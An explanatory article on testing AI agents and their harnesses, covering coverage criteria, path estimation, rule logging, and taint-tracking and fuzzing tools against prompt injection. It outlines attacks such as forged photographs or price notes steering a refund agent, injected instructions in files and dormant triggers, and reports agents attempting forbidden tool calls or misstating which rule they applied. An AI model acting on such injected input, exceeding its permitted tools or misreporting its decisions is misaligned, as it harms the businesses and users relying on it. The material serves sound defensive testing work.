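HarnessTester emphasizes contracts, the requirements that components must meet for their interaction to be valid. For example, one component may require every tool call to contain certain fields, or every result to match the call that produced it. A test that breaks a contract may crash before it reaches the intended code, or report a bug that can't occur in practice. In one false alarm, a test left a required command out of a tool call and then failed because the harness did not make up for the omission.

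The model's instructions therefore list general rules for respecting contracts. The model can also request the definition of any class or function by name, to check which fields an object needs before building it.

HarnessTester raised the average branch coverage of model-dependent code by 25.41 percentage points, from about 41% to 67%, with GPT-5-mini as the model and a two-hour limit per agent. This gain was 84.76% larger than that of the best existing tool for each agent. A version without the contract support gained about half as much. The number of orchestration conditions that tests fully covered rose from 14 to 41, out of 98. The smallest gain was in OpenClaw's mutation score, which rose by 0.39 points, partly because the project had nearly 47,000 mutants.

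The researchers then tested whether higher coverage helps find real bugs. They collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the ten agents and no existing test had exposed. Each tool received the location of the faulty code but no description of the bug. A test counted if it failed on the faulty version, passed on the corrected one, and manual review confirmed that it exposed the same bug.

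HarnessTester found 43 of the 250 bugs, and the best existing tools found 2. Without contract support, it found 15. The comparison may overstate its advantage somewhat, since tools that aim to increase coverage often discard tests that fail, and a test has to fail to reveal a bug. HarnessTester missed the other 207 bugs even though it had information about where to look. But it was cheap, at $1.80 for each bug it found.

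The researchers also tested the latest versions of the agents, where the bugs weren't known in advance. They picked 100 functions from each codebase and examined every test failure by hand. They identified 122 bugs, of which 88 were new. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77. The paper doesn't include the number of failures that were false alarms, which would affect how much work the method creates for a developer.

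Despite its high coverage, Kimi Code had five of the 122 bugs, three of them new. Browser Use, with branch coverage of about 25%, had 23. The researchers examined the same number of functions in both, so the difference is some evidence that better-tested agents have fewer bugs of this kind. However, two projects are far too few to establish a trend.

### Two bugs that select the wrong branch

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It can save a history of its actions to a file, and before doing so it should replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders. The code that cleans a list has three branches for each item:

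- If the item is text, replace any secrets in it.
- If the item is a set of named fields, clean each field.
- Otherwise, leave the item unchanged.

The last branch is harmless when the item is a number. But an item can also be another list, as in a table where each row is a list of cells. An inner list is neither text nor a set of named fields, so the code handles it in the last branch, and any secret inside it goes into the file.

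HarnessTester's test put an invented password in such a table. It also had to build a valid action, place it in a valid model reply, add the reply to a history and read the saved file. Neither HarnessTester without contract support nor CoverUp, the best existing tool for Python, found the bug. The developers fixed it by making the code also clean lists inside lists.

Full branch coverage might not have exposed this bug. A list containing a word, a set of fields and the number 5 runs all three branches, and the code handles every item correctly. The developers needed a test in which an item took the last branch when it shouldn't have.

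This error affects what the agent saves, whereas other bugs change what it does next. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 reported bugs that occur only when a model behaves in a certain way and the harness mishandles it. The reports came from Codex, Gemini CLI and the agent-building frameworks LangChain and CrewAI.

In one report, Codex ran a command that started a second process. When the command exceeded its time limit, the harness killed the main process, but the second process survived and kept the command's output channel open. The harness was waiting for that channel to close, so Codex stayed in its "working" state when it should have moved to a failure state and tried another command.

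The condition "the command is still working" evaluated to true even though the harness had already stopped the command. A test with a simpler command could run the same timeout code and pass, because killing that command's only process would also close the channel. To expose the bug, a tester would have to think of a command that leaves another process running.

A user would eventually notice that Codex had stopped making visible progress, but 108 of the 255 bugs produced no crash, warning or repeated action to alert anyone. In one of these, Codex had edited several files when its conversation became too long, and the harness replaced the conversation with a summary that omitted the edits. Codex then drew up a new plan as if it had just started the task. The harness was right to take the branch that shortens the conversation, but the omission led Codex to misjudge whether the work had begun.

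A test could run every branch of the shortening code and still pass when the summary left out the edits, unless it checked for them. Chen and colleagues point out that such checks are hard to write because the evidence of a silent error may be scattered across a tool log, the changed files and a long conversation.

### Why a covered branch can still be a false branch

Tests of a harness usually replace the model with a mock. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends this because it makes the model's behaviour reproducible. But a mock removes the part of the agent that judges many of the conditions. If the scripted reply is "pay", the test can check that the harness pays the right amount to the right card, but not whether a real model would have had good reason to say "pay".

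In the earlier notation, the test sets the agent's verdict ĉ(o) to 1 but contains no correct verdict c(x) to compare it with. The agent could therefore still issue a refund for someone else's broken lamp, even if the refund function had full branch coverage and a mutation score of 100%.

Coverage also ignores branches that nobody wrote. Gemini CLI had no step that checked for Gupta's new folder, so a coverage report had no such branch to list as untested. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in agents that offer the same action in several ways. An agent may ask for approval when a person uses it interactively but also offer the action in an automatic mode. The study found combinations of this kind that called for a closer look in 123 of the 157 open-source projects reviewed, but it did not confirm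 that they were faults. If the automatic mode has no approval check, its code can still reach 100% coverage.

Code coverage also does not include rules that exist only in a prompt. Hasan and colleagues found that only about 1% of test functions dealt with prompts, so a developer who changes the wording of a refund rule often has no test that shows whether the agent's decisions have changed.

Tests that try to mislead the agent are also rare. Of the projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed, 137 had conventional tests and 95 had tests related to security or safety, but only 8 had tests specifically for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. These counts overlap. Browser Use, for example, has security tests that check whether the agent can visit a forbidden website. They would pass even if a false price on a permitted website could lead the agent to buy.

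## Counting the paths an agent workflow can take

A test suite can run every branch of an agent's code and still miss most of the ways those branches combine. A path is one complete sequence of choices from the start of a task to its end. If a task contains n successive conditions with two outcomes each, it has 2n branch outcomes but 2ⁿ paths. Ten conditions have 20 outcomes and 1,024 paths. Two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, could cover all 20 outcomes but would follow only two of the 1,024 paths.

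Untested paths matter when an error depends on a combination of branches. Suppose the refund agent's harness converts euro prices to dollars, then recalculates the total if the customer used a discount code, but mistakenly uses the unconverted price if they didn't. Testing a euro order with a discount and a dollar order without one runs every branch, and the harness handles both correctly. But if a customer paid €95 without a discount, the harness compares 95 with the $100 limit and allows the refund, even if €95 is worth more than $100.

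Loops remove the upper limit on the number of paths. An agent that can call any of five tools at each step, and stop at any point, has 12,207,031 possible sequences of up to ten calls, and infinitely many if the number of calls isn't limited. Some of these sequences can't happen (for example, the agent can't examine a photograph that the customer hasn't sent), but far too many remain to test one by one.

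### Testing each condition separately

Engineers who write safety-critical software for aircraft and cars use a compromise called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must make each condition both true and false, and show that each can change the outcome by itself. If the refund agent pays only when three conditions hold, four tests are enough.

| Damaged | Under $100 | Not yet refunded | Correct branch |
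|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hand over |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hand over |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hand over |

Each of the last three tests differs from the first in one condition, so the change of branch must come from that condition. Testing every combination would take eight tests. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2^n, so the difference grows quickly. *Agent Branch Coverage*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co from May 2026, gives the example of 16 conditions, which need 17 well-chosen tests instead of 65,536.

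The post recommends the general idea for agents but warns that the mathematics doesn't apply cleanly to a probabilistic interpreter. MC/DC compares two runs and attributes the difference in outcome to the one condition that changed. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the difference may be due to chance. An agent that ignored the photograph and paid at random half the time would still have a 25% chance of paying in the first test and handing over in the second. Conversely, an agent that was right 95% of the time, independently on each test, would have only a 42% chance of getting all 17 right.

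Changing one condition at a time is also hard. A photograph of a different lamp may change how the model assesses the price as well as the damage, because the model processes all its input together. The four tests work as intended for conditions that code evaluates, such as the price limit. To test the model's assessment of the damage, the tester needs several photographs and many runs of each case.

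### Counting connections instead of paths

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) avoids the explosion of paths by counting the connections in a workflow. It represents each multi-agent system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. The edges show which tools each agent may and may not use, and which agents it can pass a task to. Each agent and each edge is an obligation, meaning that at least one test must exercise it.

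They applied this to ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. The workflows contain 49 agents and 47 tools and produce 403 obligations under four criteria.

| Criterion | What a test must show | Obligations | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent coverage | The agent takes part | 49 | Not in the main results |
| Allowed-tool coverage | The agent calls a tool it may use | 65 | 45 (69.2%) |
| Restricted-tool coverage | A ban on a tool comes into play | 248 | 23 forbidden calls attempted (9.3%) |
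| Delegation coverage | One agent passes a task to another | 41 | 31 (75.6%) |

The abstract gives different results, 54 of 75 for allowed tools and 36 of 48 for delegation. The table's figures are more credible because they match the results for the individual workflows and add up to 403.

For each obligation, a language model writes a test in the form of an ordinary user's message, which must not name the tool or agent it is meant to reach. The system runs the message and checks the record of calls for the required event. If the event didn't happen, the model is given a record of what the agents did and tries again, up to five times. In one case, the test had to make a general assistant pass a user to a Spanish-speaking agent. The first three messages failed because the assistant answered them itself. In the fourth, the user said they would be happy to be connected to someone who could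 help in Spanish, and the assistant transferred them.

Tests usually succeeded when the target was one step from the first agent, and they exercised all seven allowed-tool edges in the four simplest workflows. They often failed when the request had to pass through two agents or when two specialists had similar jobs. Five failed messages don't prove that an edge is unreachable, so a developer still has to find out whether the workflow or the test is at fault. Xiong and colleagues found a similar difficulty in harness code, where existing tests covered every outcome for only 21.71% of the conditions that depend on an agent's accumulated context.

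The restricted-tool figure means something different, because each of its 23 observations is a failure by the agent. In one workflow, a request for recent viral posts led a social media agent to try a web search that it wasn't allowed to make. Under the paper's definition, a refusal can also show that a test exercised a ban, but the experiment counted only attempted calls. A workflow whose agents never attempted a forbidden call would score zero, so the 23 observations are useful as a list of weaknesses, but the 9.3% doesn't measure coverage.

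In all ten workflows, the number of restricted agent and tool pairs equals the number of pairs not on the allowed list, so each workflow appears to ban every pair it doesn't permit. The number of banned pairs grows quickly as agents and tools are added. The largest workflow, with 12 agents and 12 tools, has 12 permitted pairs and 132 restricted ones.

All the results come from a single run in which GPT-4.1 mini wrote the tests and acted as the agents, and stand-ins replaced the real tools. The experiment took almost 11 hours, nearly half of it on the largest workflow.

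The graph doesn't include the conditions for taking each edge, which is its main limitation for finding misfires. Suppose the refund agent can call a payment tool or delegate to a second agent that prepares cases for staff. If it paid a refund for an intact lamp in one test and handed over a valid claim in another, the tests would exercise both edges even though it chose the wrong branch both times. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that their criteria don't measure whether an answer is correct. When they made a tool return malformed data, one of their agents sometimes produced plausible content from it, and the test passed because the agent had called the right tool without crashing.

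### Estimating the paths nobody has seen

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates the number of possible decision paths from a sample. He defines a decision path as the sequence of actions in a run, together with the tool used in each. Decision-path coverage is the number of distinct paths the tests have produced, divided by the estimated number of possible paths.

The estimate comes from Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If a survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed others. If d is the number of distinct paths observed, f₁ the number observed exactly once and f₂ the number observed exactly twice, the estimated total is

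d + f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose tests of the refund agent produce 12 paths, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16 paths, so the coverage is 12/16, or 75%.

Chao1 is a lower bound on the expected total, so this coverage figure tends to flatter the tests. To see why, suppose path i appears λᵢ times on average in a set of tests of this size, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. Then the expected numbers of paths that appear zero times, once and twice are

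F₀ = Σ e^(−λᵢ), F₁ = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and F₂ = ½ Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives F₁² ≤ 2F₀F₂, so F₀ is at least F₁²/(2F₂). The two sides are equal only if every path is equally common, which is unlikely for an agent that handles mostly routine claims. A thousand paths that each occur once in a million runs would hardly affect f₁ or f₂, so the estimate would miss nearly all of them. If the refund agent really had 30 paths, its coverage would be 40%.

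Coverage can also fall when testing improves. If one more test produces a thirteenth path, f₁ rises to five and the estimate to 19.25, so coverage drops from 75% to about 68%. Bhardwaj notes this effect and shows that it fades as the number of observed paths grows. A developer who required coverage to rise with every new test would reject some useful tests.

For agents whose steps follow an explicit graph, Bhardwaj also suggests listing every path up to a maximum length. The resulting count is an upper limit, since some of those paths may be impossible in practice. If the refund agent's graph allowed 40 paths, the 12 observed would be at least 30% of the possible ones. The tester could then report a range of 30% to 75%.

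But a path records only actions and tool names. Looking up an order, examining a photograph and paying is the same path whether the photograph shows the customer's lamp or somebody else's. An extra reasoning step creates a new path even if it changes nothing important. A tester looking for misfires would do better to record the verdict on each condition as well.

### Logging which prompt rules fire

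The tianpan.co post describes a way to record these verdicts for rules that exist only in a prompt. The developer gives each rule an identifier, and the agent must return both its action and the identifier of the rule it applied. After the tests, a program counts how often each identifier appeared.

The post's author worked with a team whose support agent had passed a 240-case test suite for six months. The team then changed one sentence in the prompt to adjust the agent's tone. The next day, requests to hand customers over to a person tripled, but the test results did not change. The agent had started handing over borderline cases, and the suite contained none.

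When a team the author advised first counted its rules this way, it found that three had not fired in any of its 240 cases. Another had fired in 192, which the author took as a sign that a fallback rule was hiding failures elsewhere. Two rules the team had considered redundant were the only ones that served a particular kind of user. This is one practitioner's account, and it doesn't include the prompt or the data. The author also claims, without a source, that 80% of a planner's branches have never run in tests.

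For the refund agent, the log might look like this after 200 test claims. The figures are invented.

| Rule | Correct rule for | Fired in | Fired correctly in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAY: damaged and under $100 | 90 claims | 97 | 86 |
| LIMIT: $100 or more | 60 claims | 59 | 58 |
| INTACT: no visible damage | 50 claims | 44 | 40 |
| UNCLEAR: ask for a better photograph | 0 claims | 0 | 0 |

The "fired in" column shows that UNCLEAR never ran, but not whether it should have. To find that out and to catch misfires, the tester has to label each claim with the correct rule. Here the labels show that UNCLEAR was not the correct rule for any claim, so the tester should add some dark photographs. PAY fired wrongly in 11 claims and failed to fire in four where it should have. Without labels, the tester would see 97 payments but not how many claims were valid, and would miss both kinds of error.

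The identifier is the model's own account of what it did, so it can be wrong. An agent might report LIMIT and then call the payment tool. The harness can catch such contradictions by comparing the identifier with the tool call, but if the agent reports PAY and then pays, the match doesn't prove that the PAY rule influenced the model. Asking for an identifier may also change how the model decides, so the developer should use the same format in testing and in production.

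### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose a tester runs the refund agent on 300 claims and it never takes a certain branch. If the branch has probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

So at 95% confidence, the tester can say only that the branch occurs in fewer than about 1% of runs. A shop with 10,000 claims a month could still see it nearly 100 times a month. For small probabilities, the limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs in which the branch never occurs.

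Bhardwaj estimates that a complex task costs $5 to $15 per run on a frontier model, so 30,000 runs would cost at least $150,000. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $900.

A tester also needs many runs to show that an agent is usually right. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. If the agent must be right at least 85% of the time, 45 correct results out of 50 are inconclusive because the true rate could plausibly be below 80%, even though the observed rate is 90%. With 180 correct results out of 200, the agent passes.

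These calculations assume that the test claims resemble the claims the agent will receive. Three hundred runs of one claim provide evidence about that claim only. If p(z) is the probability that claim z leads to a wrongful payment, random testing estimates the average of p(z) over ordinary claims, but an attacker looks for the claim that makes p(z) as large as possible.

Suppose one kind of borrowed photograph gets the agent to pay a claim 90% of the time, but only one ordinary claim in 10,000 contains such a photograph. The probability of this error is then 0.009% per claim on average, so 300 random claims have a 97% chance of never producing it. A fraudster who discovers the trick can use it in every claim. More random runs would improve the estimate of accidental errors, but they are an inefficient way to find this one. A dormant trigger can be even harder to find, because it has no chance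 of firing until the right date or event.

### Who can write to each condition

To account for an attacker, the tester can list the data each condition reads and who can write that data. The list should also record who has the authority to decide whether the condition is met, following the question Kariyappa and colleagues ask about sources.

| Condition | What the agent reads | Who can write it | Who should settle it |
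|---|---|---|---|
| A claim has arrived | The email's subject line | Anyone | A customer with a recent order |
| The lamp arrived damaged | The photograph and message | The customer | Someone who can inspect the lamp |
| The lamp cost under $100 | The order record, with the customer's note | The shop and the customer | The shop |
| The order has no earlier refund | The payments database | The payment service | The payment service |
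| The customer prefers a refund | The conversation | The customer | The customer |
| The model's output contains "pay" | The model's reply | Everyone whose text the model read | Nobody by assertion alone |

The third row is easy to get wrong because the customer's note can contain a forged price, even though only the shop can change the price field. The list must therefore describe everything in the model's input when it evaluates the condition.

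The last row shows why the list has to follow data through intermediate steps. Let W(v) be the set of sources that can influence a value v. If a program or model computes v from inputs u₁, …, uₘ, then

W(v) = W(u₁) ∪ … ∪ W(uₘ).

A model's reply may depend on anything in its context, so W(v) for a reply includes every source the model has read. A condition is exposed if W(v) includes a source that shouldn't decide it. By this rule, a check for the word "pay" is exposed even though the harness runs it in ordinary code.

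The harness can reduce this exposure by reading the price field and the payments database itself and refusing to pay unless both checks pass. The customer then can't change the results of those checks. A false photograph may still get him a refund on a $90 lamp, but not on a $240 one. More generally, an attacker who can influence k of n conditions has at most 2ᵏ combinations to choose from in a given situation, because the facts determine the rest. With three exposed conditions out of ten, that is eight combinations instead of 1,024.

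For each exposed condition, the tester keeps the facts the same and changes only what the attacker can write. One test might pair an intact lamp with a photograph of somebody else's broken one. Another might include an order note that lists the price of a $240 lamp as $24. The agent should hand over in both tests, so any payment is a misfire. If customers' photographs are the agent's only evidence of damage, it may fail the first test however good the model is.

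### Tools that trace the routes automatically

Writing this list by hand is practical for six conditions but not for a large workflow. Several tools automate part of the work using taint analysis, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through a program.

Some analyzers examine an agent's code without running it. *Agent Audit* (2026) marks function inputs and model replies as untrusted, then checks whether they can reach dangerous operations such as running a command or querying a database. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from dangerous tools and works backwards to find other tools that could supply their inputs, including through saved files and database records. It found 2,388 possible tool chains in 20 agent applications with 998 tools, and 91.5% of the chains in a manually checked sample were correct.

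Wu and colleagues also had to get each agent to follow the chain they wanted to test. Their first prompts succeeded for 27% of chains. The rate rose to 95% after the system compared each run with the intended chain and revised the prompt. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which required more than one tool.

These methods follow data into the arguments of a call. They could detect that text from a refund claim ends up in a database command, but not that the agent's decision to call the payment tool depends on a photograph, because the payment's amount and recipient may come entirely from the shop's records.

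*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to tracing that decision by turning the record of a run into a graph of dependencies. For each proposed action, a language model identifies which earlier prompts and observations led to the choice of tool, and which supplied each argument. Each item has an integrity level, and a result that depends on several items takes the lowest of their levels. AgentArmor blocks the action if low-integrity data influences something that requires high integrity.

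On the AgentDojo benchmark of prompt injection attacks, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 72%. Many of its failures occurred when the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file and an attacker had added an instruction to that file. Blocking all such instructions stopped more attacks but also more legitimate work. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may infer the dependencies wrongly, and they exclude tools that misreport their output.

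Applied to the refund agent, AgentArmor should find that the decision to pay depends on the customer's photograph. Its graph can show who influenced the decision but not whether the lamp is broken, so a strict policy would block every refund based on a photograph, while a lenient one would also allow fraudulent refunds.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) examine the record of an agent's run after it has finished. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for what they call implicit control influence, where untrusted data changes which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call. It replaces the data with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports that the data influenced the decision.

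NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases of this kind in the team's own benchmark, compared with 17 for Fides, which mainly checks whether a route exists between a source and a tool. Across all 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 187 of 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms. The agent in these tests used GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of real influences it found fell to 54.7%, partly because that model refused some of the attacks before they could influence a call.

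The method can miss an influence when several sources support the same decision, because it removes them one at a time. If a claim includes a false photograph and a courier's false report, and either is enough to get the claim paid, removing one would not stop the payment. NeuroTaint might therefore report that neither influenced the decision. Removing both together would reveal their influence, but the number of possible groups of sources grows as quickly as the number of paths.

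Attackers can choose their input, so fuzzers search for inputs that cause failures. A fuzzer makes many small changes to a test input, runs each version and keeps the ones that produce new behavior. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) starts with one test input for each route it finds from an untrusted source to a dangerous function. It then fuzzes each group of routes that end at the same function for up to eight rounds of changes or 15 minutes.

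Conventional fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code branches. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that this works poorly for agents, because the same harness code may run whether the model chooses to read a file or overwrite it. VeriGrey instead keeps inputs that produce a new sequence of tool calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, the researchers report 33% higher effectiveness at finding prompt injection vulnerabilities than a fuzzer that lacks this feedback and VeriGrey's other improvements.

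Even tracking the sequence of tool calls may not be enough to detect branch steering. When the refund agent pays for someone else's broken lamp, it makes the same calls in the same order as for an honest claim, so a fuzzer that looks only for new sequences would discard the input. A fuzzer for the refund agent could also record the rule identifier and the correct verdict for each test claim, and keep any input that brings the two closer to disagreeing. The tester would still need to supply the correct verdicts, since neither the code nor the record of calls contains them.
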